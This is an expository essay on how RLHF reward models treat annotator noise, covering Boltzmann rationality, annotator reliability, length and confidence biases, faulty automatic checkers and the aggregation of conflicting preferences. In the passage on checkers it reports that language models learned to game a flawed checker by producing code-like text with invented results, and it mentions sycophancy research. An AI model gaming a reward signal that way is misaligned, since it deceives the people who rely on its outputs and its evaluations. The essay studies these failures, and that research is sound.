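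Differences between annotators do less harm than differences between questions if questions are assigned to annotators at random. Suppose half the annotators have β = 2 and half have β = 0.5. True gaps of 1, 2 and 4 then give pooled win rates of 75%, 86% and 94%, and fitted gaps of 1.11, 1.79 and 2.76. The model compresses the large gaps but preserves their order, because every annotator becomes more accurate as the gap grows. No single β reproduces these rates, which illustrates a general result by Shirali and colleagues, cited by Freedman and colleagues. The protection disappears if a developer sends medical questions to doctors and all other questions to any available annotator, because differences between annotators then become differences between questions.

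### Thurstone's check for equal spreads

Psychologists knew about this problem in the 1920s. Makers of handwriting scales assumed that two differences in quality are equal if judges notice them equally often. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, showed that this holds only when all the samples are equally ambiguous. In one of his examples, three samples become steadily more ambiguous from worst to best. The gap between the best and middle samples is one and a half times the gap between the middle and worst, yet judges pick the better sample 71% of the time in both comparisons. In another example, two samples are equally good but one is harder to evaluate. Judges might prefer the clear one to a third, inferior sample 90 or 95% of the time, but prefer the ambiguous one to that same sample only 70 or 80% of the time.

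He thought it safe to assume that lifted weights were equally ambiguous, since the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature. He thought this unlikely for English compositions, and he wanted experimenters to verify the assumption in each case. Chatbot answers are much more like compositions than weights.

A few years later, Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* provided a test of this assumption, using data from 250 Chicago high-school pupils. For each of the 78 pairs of 13 nationalities and ethnic groups, the pupils underlined the one they would rather associate with. The test compares two groups by converting each one's win rate against every other group into a point on the Gaussian curve, then plotting one set of points against the other. If the spreads are equal, the first group leads the second by the same amount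 whichever group they are compared with, so the points lie along a line with a slope of one. Thurstone's criterion for using the simple model, Case V, was a slope close to one.

The pupils' data failed Thurstone's test of equal spreads. Case V missed the observed percentages by 3.6 points on average, and Case III, which gives each group its own spread, missed them by 2.5. Some improvement was inevitable because Case III has a dozen more parameters, and Thurstone warned that his estimates of the spreads were rough. The largest spread belonged to the group on which he thought the pupils' attitudes varied most, so the spreads at least partly reflected disagreement rather than error. His test also needs many votes on every pair, which reward-model datasets do not have.

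### The maximum-entropy argument for Boltzmann rationality

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a principled reason for using Boltzmann rationality. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose all that a modeller knows about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Maximising entropy under this constraint means solving

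$$\max_P \; -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c P(c)\,r(c) = r_{\max} - \varepsilon.$$

Attach a multiplier β to the constraint on reward and another, μ, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives

$$-\log P(c) - 1 + \beta r(c) + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(c) \propto e^{\beta r(c)}.$$

This is Boltzmann rationality, and a larger shortfall ε means a smaller β. The argument requires only one fact about the person. The rule is also very general. Jeon and colleagues apply it to demonstrations, physical corrections of a robot's movements and switching a robot off, treating each as a choice from a set of options that may never have been stated explicitly.

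But the argument doesn't justify using the same β for every question. With two options, the average shortfall is the gap between them multiplied by the probability of picking the worse one. Someone whose average shortfall is 0.2 on every pair therefore picks the worse option 20% of the time when the gap is 1 and 5% of the time when it is 4. Solving for β gives 1.39 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. So a person who is equally easy to satisfy on every question, in the argument's sense, can have a different β on different questions. Jeon and colleagues do give each piece of feedback its own β when they combine several.

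The maximum-entropy assumption also leaves out everything known about how people make mistakes. An annotator who is swayed by a confident tone can fall short of the best choice by the same average amount as one who errs at random, and maximum entropy selects the random-error model because it adds no further information. That is reasonable for a modeller who knows nothing else, but a developer usually knows something about annotators' habits. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

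A different derivation keeps the logistic curve but makes β depend on the question from the start. In the economic theory of rational inattention, a person decides how closely to look, and each unit of information has a cost κ. Under the best policy, the log odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the payoff gap divided by κ, so β = 1/κ, and answers that are easy to check have a high β. Xing uses this result to motivate a model of annotators, but acknowledges that it does not strictly follow for votes pooled over many states of knowledge.

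### Evidence that reliability varies

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier picks. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% where they had rated it slightly better. The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to evaluate their models.

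These figures show that people waver, but they are weak evidence against equal noise, because a model with a single β also predicts more reversals on close pairs. The sample is also small. The 15-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors, even before accounting for the 75 comparisons coming from only ten people.

Testing for unequal β requires pairs with a known gap, which are easier to obtain in perception experiments than with chatbot answers. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that the steepness of people's choice curves varied sixfold from one person to another. A sixfold difference between questions could reverse a ranking. It is unknown whether annotators of chatbot answers differ as much.

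The evidence on knowledge and effort is less direct. Freedman and colleagues point out that three well-known RLHF projects assumed a single kind of teacher, even though annotators and researchers disagreed in 23% to 37% of cases. Some of that disagreement may be about values. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows differences in care more clearly. In its experiment with 90 paid annotators, those who got every hidden test question right were also more accurate on the remaining questions.

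### A separate β for each annotator

The most direct repair gives annotator $k$ a personal multiplier $\alpha_k$ and fits it together with the scores:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* starts all annotators with equal weight. Training raises an annotator's $\alpha_k$ each time they pick the answer that the reward model currently scores higher, and lowers it each time they pick the other one. The change is larger when the score gap is larger and the pick more surprising. Random answers move $\alpha_k$ towards zero on average, so those votes stop counting.

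The method requires a record of who cast each vote, and the annotators' comparisons have to overlap enough to connect them, although no two people need to judge the same pair. It also requires a new assumption, that the majority is right. Reversing the sign of every score and every multiplier leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so when annotators split into opposing groups, the data cannot show which group is right. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method found the correct signs about 99% of the time. If most annotators share a mistake, though, it will learn to invert the votes of the careful minority.

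Simulations suggest that assuming the wrong β makes reward learning worse. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) found that estimating expertise along with preferences beat assuming a fixed β at every level of expertise, though the fixed value was deliberately wrong. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) trained a simulated walker on feedback from four artificial teachers, each an expert on different movements. The final reward was 890 when each question went to the best-qualified teacher and 259 when teachers were chosen at random. The algorithm was given each teacher's β, which no developer would know.

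Freedman and colleagues show that a noisier annotator can be more informative than a reliable one. An annotator with a very high β picks the better answer every time, which reveals the order of the answers but not the size of the gap between them. A noisier annotator makes mistakes, and their frequency indicates how large the gap is. The paper's example of a professor with β = 0.01 is extreme, since telling a gap of 3 from a gap of 1 would take about 40,000 of that professor's answers. At β = 0.5, it would take a couple of dozen. This method works only if β is already known, and whether votes alone can separate β from utility is a harder problem.

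### Linking β to what the annotator knows

Another approach estimates reliability using information other than the votes. Before fitting the scores, a developer estimates how likely each annotator is to judge each pair correctly, perhaps from the annotator's training or the topic, and enters that estimate as β. In the example with A and B, entering the correct values divides the log odds of 1 by 0.5 and the log odds of 2 by 2. This gives leads of 2 and 1, so A ranks above B again.

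The workshop paper on unreliable feedback proposes an adjustment of this kind, based on how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true values. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave factual accuracy more weight than existing methods did.

This needs no extra votes, but it does need estimates of people's knowledge, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede that an algorithm cannot observe real people's expertise directly. Bad estimates make the results worse. If the developer swapped the two βs, A's lead would come out as 0.5 and B's as 4. Dividing by a small β also magnifies any bias. A slight lean towards longer answers, worth 0.2 in log odds, becomes 0.4 units of utility when β is 0.5. Hard questions also need far more votes. Xing proves that the number needed to tell which of two answers is better grows as $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$,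 where δ is the gap, so for the same gap a pair judged at β = 0.5 needs 16 times as many votes as one judged at β = 2.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues criticise DPO for treating pairs that divide annotators the same as unanimous ones, and they propose training guided by reliability. Giving disputed pairs less weight makes sense if the answers are close or the annotators were careless. But if annotators disagree because the merit of one answer is hard to see, giving the pair less weight makes training undervalue that answer even more.

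### Test questions with known answers

Golden questions are questions with known answers that a company hides among the ordinary ones. The company uses them to estimate each annotator's reliability and can pay a bonus to those who pass. Liu and colleagues say the answers must be certain, because the company can't judge effort from a wrong pick on a 50/50 question. The questions must also look like all the others, or annotators will take care only when they spot one. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

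Questions with certain answers are hard to find when the task is to state a preference. Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model to select the pairs on which its predictions were most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions for the most confident tenth of pairs matched the human choices more than 90% of the time. In their experiment, questions selected this way separated good annotators from poor ones better than obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The procedure is somewhat circular, though, because the model used to assess new annotators was trained on the judgements of earlier ones.

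Easy questions also measure carelessness much better than skill. On 100 pairs with a gap of 4, an annotator with β = 1 makes about two mistakes and one with β = 2 makes none, a difference too small to rely on. An annotator who answers a fifth of the questions at random makes about ten mistakes. Golden questions can therefore identify people who are not reading, but they give little indication of who would notice a subtle error.

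Annotators also adjust their effort in response to being tested. If an annotator's effort never changed, the uncertainty of a pass-or-fail test would shrink exponentially with the number of questions $n$. But an annotator who wants the bonus reduces their effort until they are only just likely to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then falls only as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of roughly 2.4.

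*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. It proposes monitoring how consistent annotators are with themselves, which needs no answer key and suits tasks where honest people disagree. But someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would easily pass this check.

### What response times add

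An annotator's speed might show whether a pair is close or just hard to judge. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at 0 and drifts at a rate $v$ equal to the utility gap, with random noise added. The person picks A when the tally reaches +1 and B when it reaches −1. Larger gaps therefore produce faster picks, which is why *ResponseRank* uses speed as a sign of strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that if we ignore the times, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model.

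The times add an equation. On average, the tally's final position equals its drift multiplied by the time taken, so

$$v = \frac{P(A) - P(B)}{\text{mean response time}}.$$

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that this ratio of average choice to average time is important in many models of decision-making. The ratio does not depend on the amount of jitter. If A's low β came from extra jitter, using the response times would recover the correct leads of 2 and 1.

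The ratio fails in the case that matters most for alignment, when annotators overlook most of what makes A better. Their tally then drifts at 0.5 instead of 2. They still pick A 73% of the time, but slowly, exactly as they would if A were only slightly better than the reference. The ratio gives A a lead of 0.5 and B a lead of 1, so it again wrongly ranks B above A.

Response times are easy to collect, since most annotation software already records them. Using them adds the assumptions that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding and that the recorded time is all spent deciding. *Preference Learning with Response Time* also assumes one reward function for everybody, while *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each annotator an individual drift. An extended version of the model adds a separate term for the time people spend taking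 in the options. For chatbot answers, this could be most of the response time, because a long answer takes a while to read even when the choice is obvious.

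## The assumption that errors average out

Giving each annotator or question its own β lets the model assume different error rates, but it still treats every error as random. If that is right, collecting more judgements always helps, because the errors average out. Two of the standard model's assumptions support this conclusion, namely that errors are independent between judgements and that they are not biased in any direction. People can violate either assumption while satisfying the other.

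### Shared errors and errors that lean one way

Suppose $n$ people rate the same answer, and write person $k$'s rating as

$$z_k = u + b + c + e_k.$$

Here $u$ is the answer's true value and $e_k$ is the person's own random error. The term $c$ is an error that everybody makes on this question, perhaps because its wording misleads them, but that is too high on some questions and too low on others. The term $b$ is a constant lean, such as an extra half point for any long answer. If $e_k$ and $c$ average zero, with variances $s_e^2$ and $s_c^2$, the mean of the $n$ ratings has an expected squared error of

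$$b^2 + s_c^2 + \frac{s_e^2}{n}.$$

Adding raters shrinks only the last term. With $b = 0.5$, $s_c = 0.5$ and $s_e = 1$, the typical error is 1.22 points with one rater, 0.84 with five and 0.71 with a hundred.

The shared error $c$ violates the assumption that errors are independent. It cancels over many different questions, so it does limited harm to a reward model, which pools votes across similar answers. The lean $b$ violates the assumption that errors have no direction. It is systematic, so adding raters or questions will not remove it.

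In paired choices, a lean adds a term to the logistic formula. If $\ell$ measures an answer's length, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(u_A - u_B) + b(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big) = \sigma\big((\beta u_A + b\ell_A) - (\beta u_B + b\ell_B)\big).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in which each answer's score is $\beta u + b\ell$. A reward model could fit these votes perfectly while scoring answers higher for being longer.

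### Five annotators who are right 70% of the time

Take five annotators who each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, independently. A majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.84.$$

The same 70% could also come from 90% accuracy on three-quarters of the questions and 10% on the rest, where the worse answer is more persuasive. A majority of five would then be right on 99% of the ordinary questions and 1% of the misleading ones, or 75% overall.

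| Annotators per question | Majority right, 70% on every question | Majority right, 90% on most and 10% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

Agreement statistics are misleading here. Two annotators agree 58% of the time if they are 70% accurate on every question, and 82% of the time in the mixed case. A developer who picked the dataset with higher agreement would therefore get the one whose errors more votes cannot fix. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers grade AI-written legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that raters may agree because they all rely on surface cues that have little to do with quality.

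### People who have no preference to report

The logistic formula also assumes that each annotator has a utility that the noise distorts. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on two lines of behavioural research to argue that annotators often have no such utility.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Apparently they had no opinion and replied to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such replies non-attitudes. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem, which is that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed preferences can shift with the form of the question. People may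 choose A over B but give B the higher number when asked to value each, or decide differently about a treatment when its 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

The two problems affect an average differently. Non-attitudes resemble the random answers that a lapse rate describes. If the guesses favour neither side, they waste money and shrink the fitted gaps without reversing them. Constructed preferences may also cancel out if different considerations occur to different people, but they won't if every annotator reacts in the same way to the same wording on the same screen. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to training on variation that follows the wording or the order of presentation.

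### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

To look for these problems, Ghafouri and colleagues needed the same person's ratings of nearly the same thing, which most RLHF datasets lack. They found two datasets with such ratings. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how closely two lists matched, with 1 as the maximum. They counted prompts as similar above 0.9 in PRISM and above 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts. They counted an annotator as inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

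By this measure, annotators were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median annotator's own rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These rates are rough and probably overestimate error. Only 65 of the 136 flagged PRISM pairs involved identical replies, so some of the others may reflect real differences in quality. In PluriHarms, more than 100 of the 240 flagged differences come from pairs in which the researchers considered one prompt worse and the annotator rated that same prompt as more harmful. The overall PRISM figure is also unstable. A robustness check in the appendix, which applies the same 0.9 threshold to 43,933 pairs, gives a rate of 55%, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the 20%.

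The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
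- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.
- Four were measurement artifacts, where the annotator seems to have misread the task. A reply that merely repeated the prompt received 47 and 1.
- One, with scores of 63 and 85 on a political statement, looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

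The sorting depended on judgement. The researchers reasoned that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting, so all 18 cases of generic small talk became non-attitudes almost by definition. Only four of the 44 cases involved judgements about contested values, the paper's main concern. Because PRISM annotators score replies within whole conversations, an identical exchange may have deserved different scores in different contexts.

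The wording test in PluriHarms is more informative about averaging. In three of its seven prompt pairs, the researchers considered both prompts to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Annotators more than 30 points apart | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
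| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Individual annotators were about equally inconsistent on the reactor and app pairs. Their inconsistencies cancelled out on the app pair, leaving the averages one point apart, but on the reactor pair the averages differed by 15 points. More annotators would only have measured that difference more precisely. The reactor prompts arguably differ in substance, since only one asks to ignore alarms, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

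### The 13-point gap and the flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency has a direction. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and for each annotator and theme computed

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of that person's ratings, drawn at random}}.$$

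A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Annotators below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. The correlation between a person's ratio and their mean harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because the less consistent annotators are also more permissive.

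They also simulated a small annotation project by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm exceeded 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but doesn't show how either number leads to 18.6%. It would be useful to compare these with the number of flips after removing half of the annotators at random, because any change of voters can flip the label of a prompt near the threshold.

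The ratio is a questionable measure of error because it doesn't compare repeated ratings of one item. Somebody who rates a mild prompt about self-harm at 20 and a severe one at 90 has a higher ratio than somebody who rates both at 90, other things equal, though the first person may be paying more attention. The 13-point gap therefore shows that the two groups of annotators differ, but not which group is mistaken. The gap is also the difference between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the abstract presents the full gap as the effect of filtering.

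It is also unclear how much of this carries over to RLHF, where annotators usually choose between two answers. A person who rates everything 13 points lower than a colleague can still make the same choices, because the shift cancels in the comparison. The reactor result is more worrying for paired choices, since reactions to wording may not cancel. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they call the effect of doing so an open question.

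### Whether a richer noise model could absorb the pattern

Defenders of current practice can point to Bradley-Terry models with extra parameters for each annotator and item, which could in principle fit whatever structure the inconsistencies have. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that treating non-attitudes and constructed preferences as points on one noise distribution hides the fact that they call for different responses. A developer should discard or downweight a non-attitude, but should ask a better question when a preference is constructed. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a lean towards permissive ratings is the pattern a standard noise model is least able to handle.

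The reply is stronger on the lean than they allow. If the data record who gave each rating, one severity parameter per annotator would easily account for a 13-point gap. But the parameter can't be used to determine the right level of severity, because raising the lenient ratings fits the data as well as lowering the strict ones. Determining that level takes evidence from outside the ratings, or a decision about whose standard to use. Their point about treatment holds up better, since no parameter improves a badly worded question.

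Ghafouri and colleagues argue against another possible explanation, that the annotators weren't paying attention. They say the inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks.

They recommend showing each annotator about 5% of their items a second time, at least 20 items after the original. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, this check adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. Like other tests of self-consistency, it reveals random error but not consistent bias.

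### Longer answers

Of the biases in human judgments, the preference for longer answers has the best recent evidence. Yang and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to compare the answers. The lawyers picked the better answer 67% of the time, but the better answer was also the longer one in over 99% of pairs, so this result could not separate the effect of quality from that of length.

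In a follow-up, the researchers kept each excellent answer but regenerated the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent answer by roughly as many words as it had previously been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers then rejudged 300 pairs, with the order on screen randomised. They had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change, and chose it 43.7% of the time after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 11 to 41 percentage points.

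To separate the two influences, suppose that quality adds $q$ to the log odds of choosing the excellent answer, and that being longer adds $b$. Then

$$q + b = \log\frac{0.703}{0.297} = 0.86, \qquad q - b = \log\frac{0.437}{0.563} = -0.25,$$

so $q = 0.30$ and $b = 0.56$. Being longer counted for almost twice as much as being better. Yang and colleagues reach a similar split in percentage points, attributing about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage to length. If every lawyer had a 43.7% chance of being right on a reversed pair, a majority of 101 lawyers would be right only about 10% of the time.

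The size of the length difference seemed to matter little. In the original data, the lawyers picked the better answer 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs closest in length and 66% of the time in the quarter furthest apart. They may have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was.

Some of this may not be bias. A longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating the weaker answers may have changed their quality as well as their length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length effects from reward models, also acknowledges that people often want detail, which takes space, and that some users explicitly ask for it. A developer who removed all credit for length could create a bias toward shorter answers.

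The preference for longer answers also varies with the setting. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges against human annotators, people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, where the longer one won 85.6% of the comparisons on relevance. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that annotators had a weak tendency to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A single correction for length would not suit both datasets.

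A preference for longer answers does the most harm when it conflicts with something more important, such as safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairwise judgements of answers to clinical cases. The winning answers were systematically longer, and answers with higher Bradley-Terry scores tended to do worse on the criteria most relevant to safety. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that length caused the unsafe choices.

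### Position, confidence and agreement

Raters' preference for a position on the screen is easy to neutralise by randomising the order of the answers, which turns a systematic error into something like extra random noise. Suppose answer A leads answer B by 1 on the logistic scale and appearing first adds 0.5. If A always comes first, the fitted gap is 1.5. If each answer comes first half the time, A wins 82% of the votes when it comes first and 62% when B does. The pooled rate of 72% gives a fitted gap of 0.94, close to the true gap. A preference for length is harder to neutralise because an answer's length is the same in either position.

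Position bias may not be much of a problem for human annotators. *Cheems* found that its annotators had no significant preference for either position, while GPT-4o tended to prefer the later answer. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first position on every criterion and in every language.

The main evidence on confident tone and agreement comes from two papers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that an assertive tone distorted how many factual errors annotators perceived. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analysed a public preference dataset in which people chose between answers to prompts they had written. These people were more likely to choose an answer that matched their own views. As with the preference for longer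 answers, some of this preference could be legitimate, because people's views may be correct. A preference for a confident tone is harder to justify, because tone adds nothing to the accuracy of a factual claim.

### Whether training survives biased labels

Machine-learning researchers have good reasons not to worry much about bad labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data with far more wrong labels than right ones. For handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. On average, only 11 labels in 101 were correct, against 10 for each wrong digit, yet accuracy on clean test images stayed above 90%. Noisier data required more correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000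 when there were 50.

They also tested errors with a pattern. In one experiment, the wrong labels favoured the digits that networks most often confuse with the correct one. Performance hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. This is the best evidence for optimism, because it shows that a network can learn the right answers despite predictable errors, as long as the correct label remains slightly more common than any wrong one.

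The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that a network trained to predict labels learns which label is most likely for each kind of input. If people reliably prefer the wrong answer on some recognisable kind of question, the most accurate prediction of their label is that wrong answer, and more data or a more capable network will make the prediction more accurate. Rolnick and colleagues did not test this case. In their experiments, the errors depended on the correct digit but not on the particular image, so no group of images had mostly wrong labels for a reason the network could detect. They explicitly assumed that bad labels come from a random process, not an adversary.

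A similar dispute has arisen over reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which accept or reject a model's answers to problems in mathematics or programming. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects right ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

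*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, shows that random errors multiply the training signal by $J$. With 40% of verdicts flipped at random, $J$ is 0.2, so the signal is weak but still points in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which also analyses $J$, finds that learning can succeed whenever $J$ is positive and collapses when it is negative.

However, an average can hide the problem. If the five annotators above were 70% accurate at both accepting and rejecting answers on every question, $J$ would be 0.4. In the mixed case, $J$ would be 0.8 on three-quarters of the questions and −0.8 on the rest, which also averages 0.4, but training would push the wrong way on a quarter of the questions.

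Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of patterned errors by training two small language models on decimal arithmetic and building specific faults into the program that checked their answers. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% of answers right to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. A checker that rejected correct answers written in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" kept performance below the level reached with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", performance fell to nearly zero as the models began writing code-like text with invented results.

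The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number, on either side. Halving that range by accepting errors on only one side reduced the number of wrong answers the checker accepted at the start, but the models ended up worse.

These experiments also partly support the optimists. Wrongful rejections did little lasting damage, and using an accurate checker once every ten steps mostly repaired the runs that had got stuck, though not the ones that had collapsed. The faults were also artificial. An automatic checker applies its rule every time, whereas people who favour long answers do so only more often than not. A model can also learn to exploit an evaluator's errors, a problem that doesn't arise with a fixed set of labels.

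Both sides' results fit the rule that biased labels do limited harm as long as the right answer is the most common label on every kind of question the model can recognise. The two sides disagree about how often human judgements fail to meet that condition. They seem to have failed in the follow-up by Yang and colleagues, where experienced lawyers chose the better answer only 43.7% of the time when the worse one was longer. With 300 independent judgements, that rate would be about two standard errors below 50%. But the judgements came from 12 people, so the true rate could be above 50%.

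In RLHF, it may not be enough for the right answer to rank first. Rolnick and colleagues counted only whether the network's top choice was correct, but a system trained with a drift penalty also responds to the size of each reward gap, which a bias can distort without changing which answer ranks first. On the estimates from the lawyers' choices, an excellent answer's reward would exceed a weaker answer's by 0.30 if the two were equally long and by 0.86 if the weaker one were shorter. The training signal would be nearly three times as strong in the second case.

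## The assumption that all annotators share one scale of value

Under the standard model, every annotator $i$ has the same latent utility for an answer $A$, $u_i(A) = u(A)$, and any disagreement between annotators is noise around it. This assumption fails when annotators want different things, even if none of them misjudges an answer's value as a biased annotator would. The reward model still gives each answer a single score, so fitting it combines their preferences by a rule that the developer may never have considered.

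### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose A is better than B by 2 for 60% of users, while B is better than A by 10 for the other 40%. Every user follows a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) = 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.53,$$

so the fitted model puts A ahead by 0.11. On average, though, users are better off with B, by 2.8, because $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.8$. More votes would only confirm that A wins 53% of the time.

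The logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so the votes barely reflect how strongly the minority feels. A would win 58% of comparisons if the minority preferred B by 2, and 53% if they preferred B by 1,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, find the same effect in reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of their features. When the feature differences between the compared answers are Gaussian, the fit recovers the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences, where each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. Users who feel strongly nearly always choose the same answer from a given pair, so they get almost no weight.

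*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the few who need the money.

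Average utility is a debatable target. An average counts one person's unit of utility the same as another's, and votes cannot establish that the units match. Since votes reveal only β times utility, the minority might have a gap of 2 and β = 5, which would mean ordinary preferences and consistent choices. A would then be the better answer on average after all. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

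In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend averaging people's utilities by ruling out the alternatives. Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities doesn't change how that person votes, but it can change who is worst off, so votes alone don't determine what a rule such as "help the worst-off user" would choose. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem, and they see no good reason to weight people unequally.

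### Why the fitted scores follow Borda scores

With only two answers, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the higher score to the one that wins more votes. To analyze cases with more answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the idea of hidden context, which is anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks answers by Borda score, the share of comparisons against other answers that an answer wins.

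The reason is visible in the loss. At its minimum, the slope with respect to each answer's score $r_a$ is zero, which requires

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a \succ b).$$

Here $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of all votes that favour $a$ over $b$, and both sums count $a$ against itself as half a win. The right-hand side is $a$'s total number of wins. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. This argument does not require the annotators to agree or their votes to fit a logistic curve.

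If everyone shares one utility and follows the Bradley-Terry model, Borda scores rank the answers correctly. Otherwise, an answer's rank can depend on which other answers people compared it with. Shirali and colleagues give an example of this with two equally common types of user, and show that DPO also follows Borda scores.

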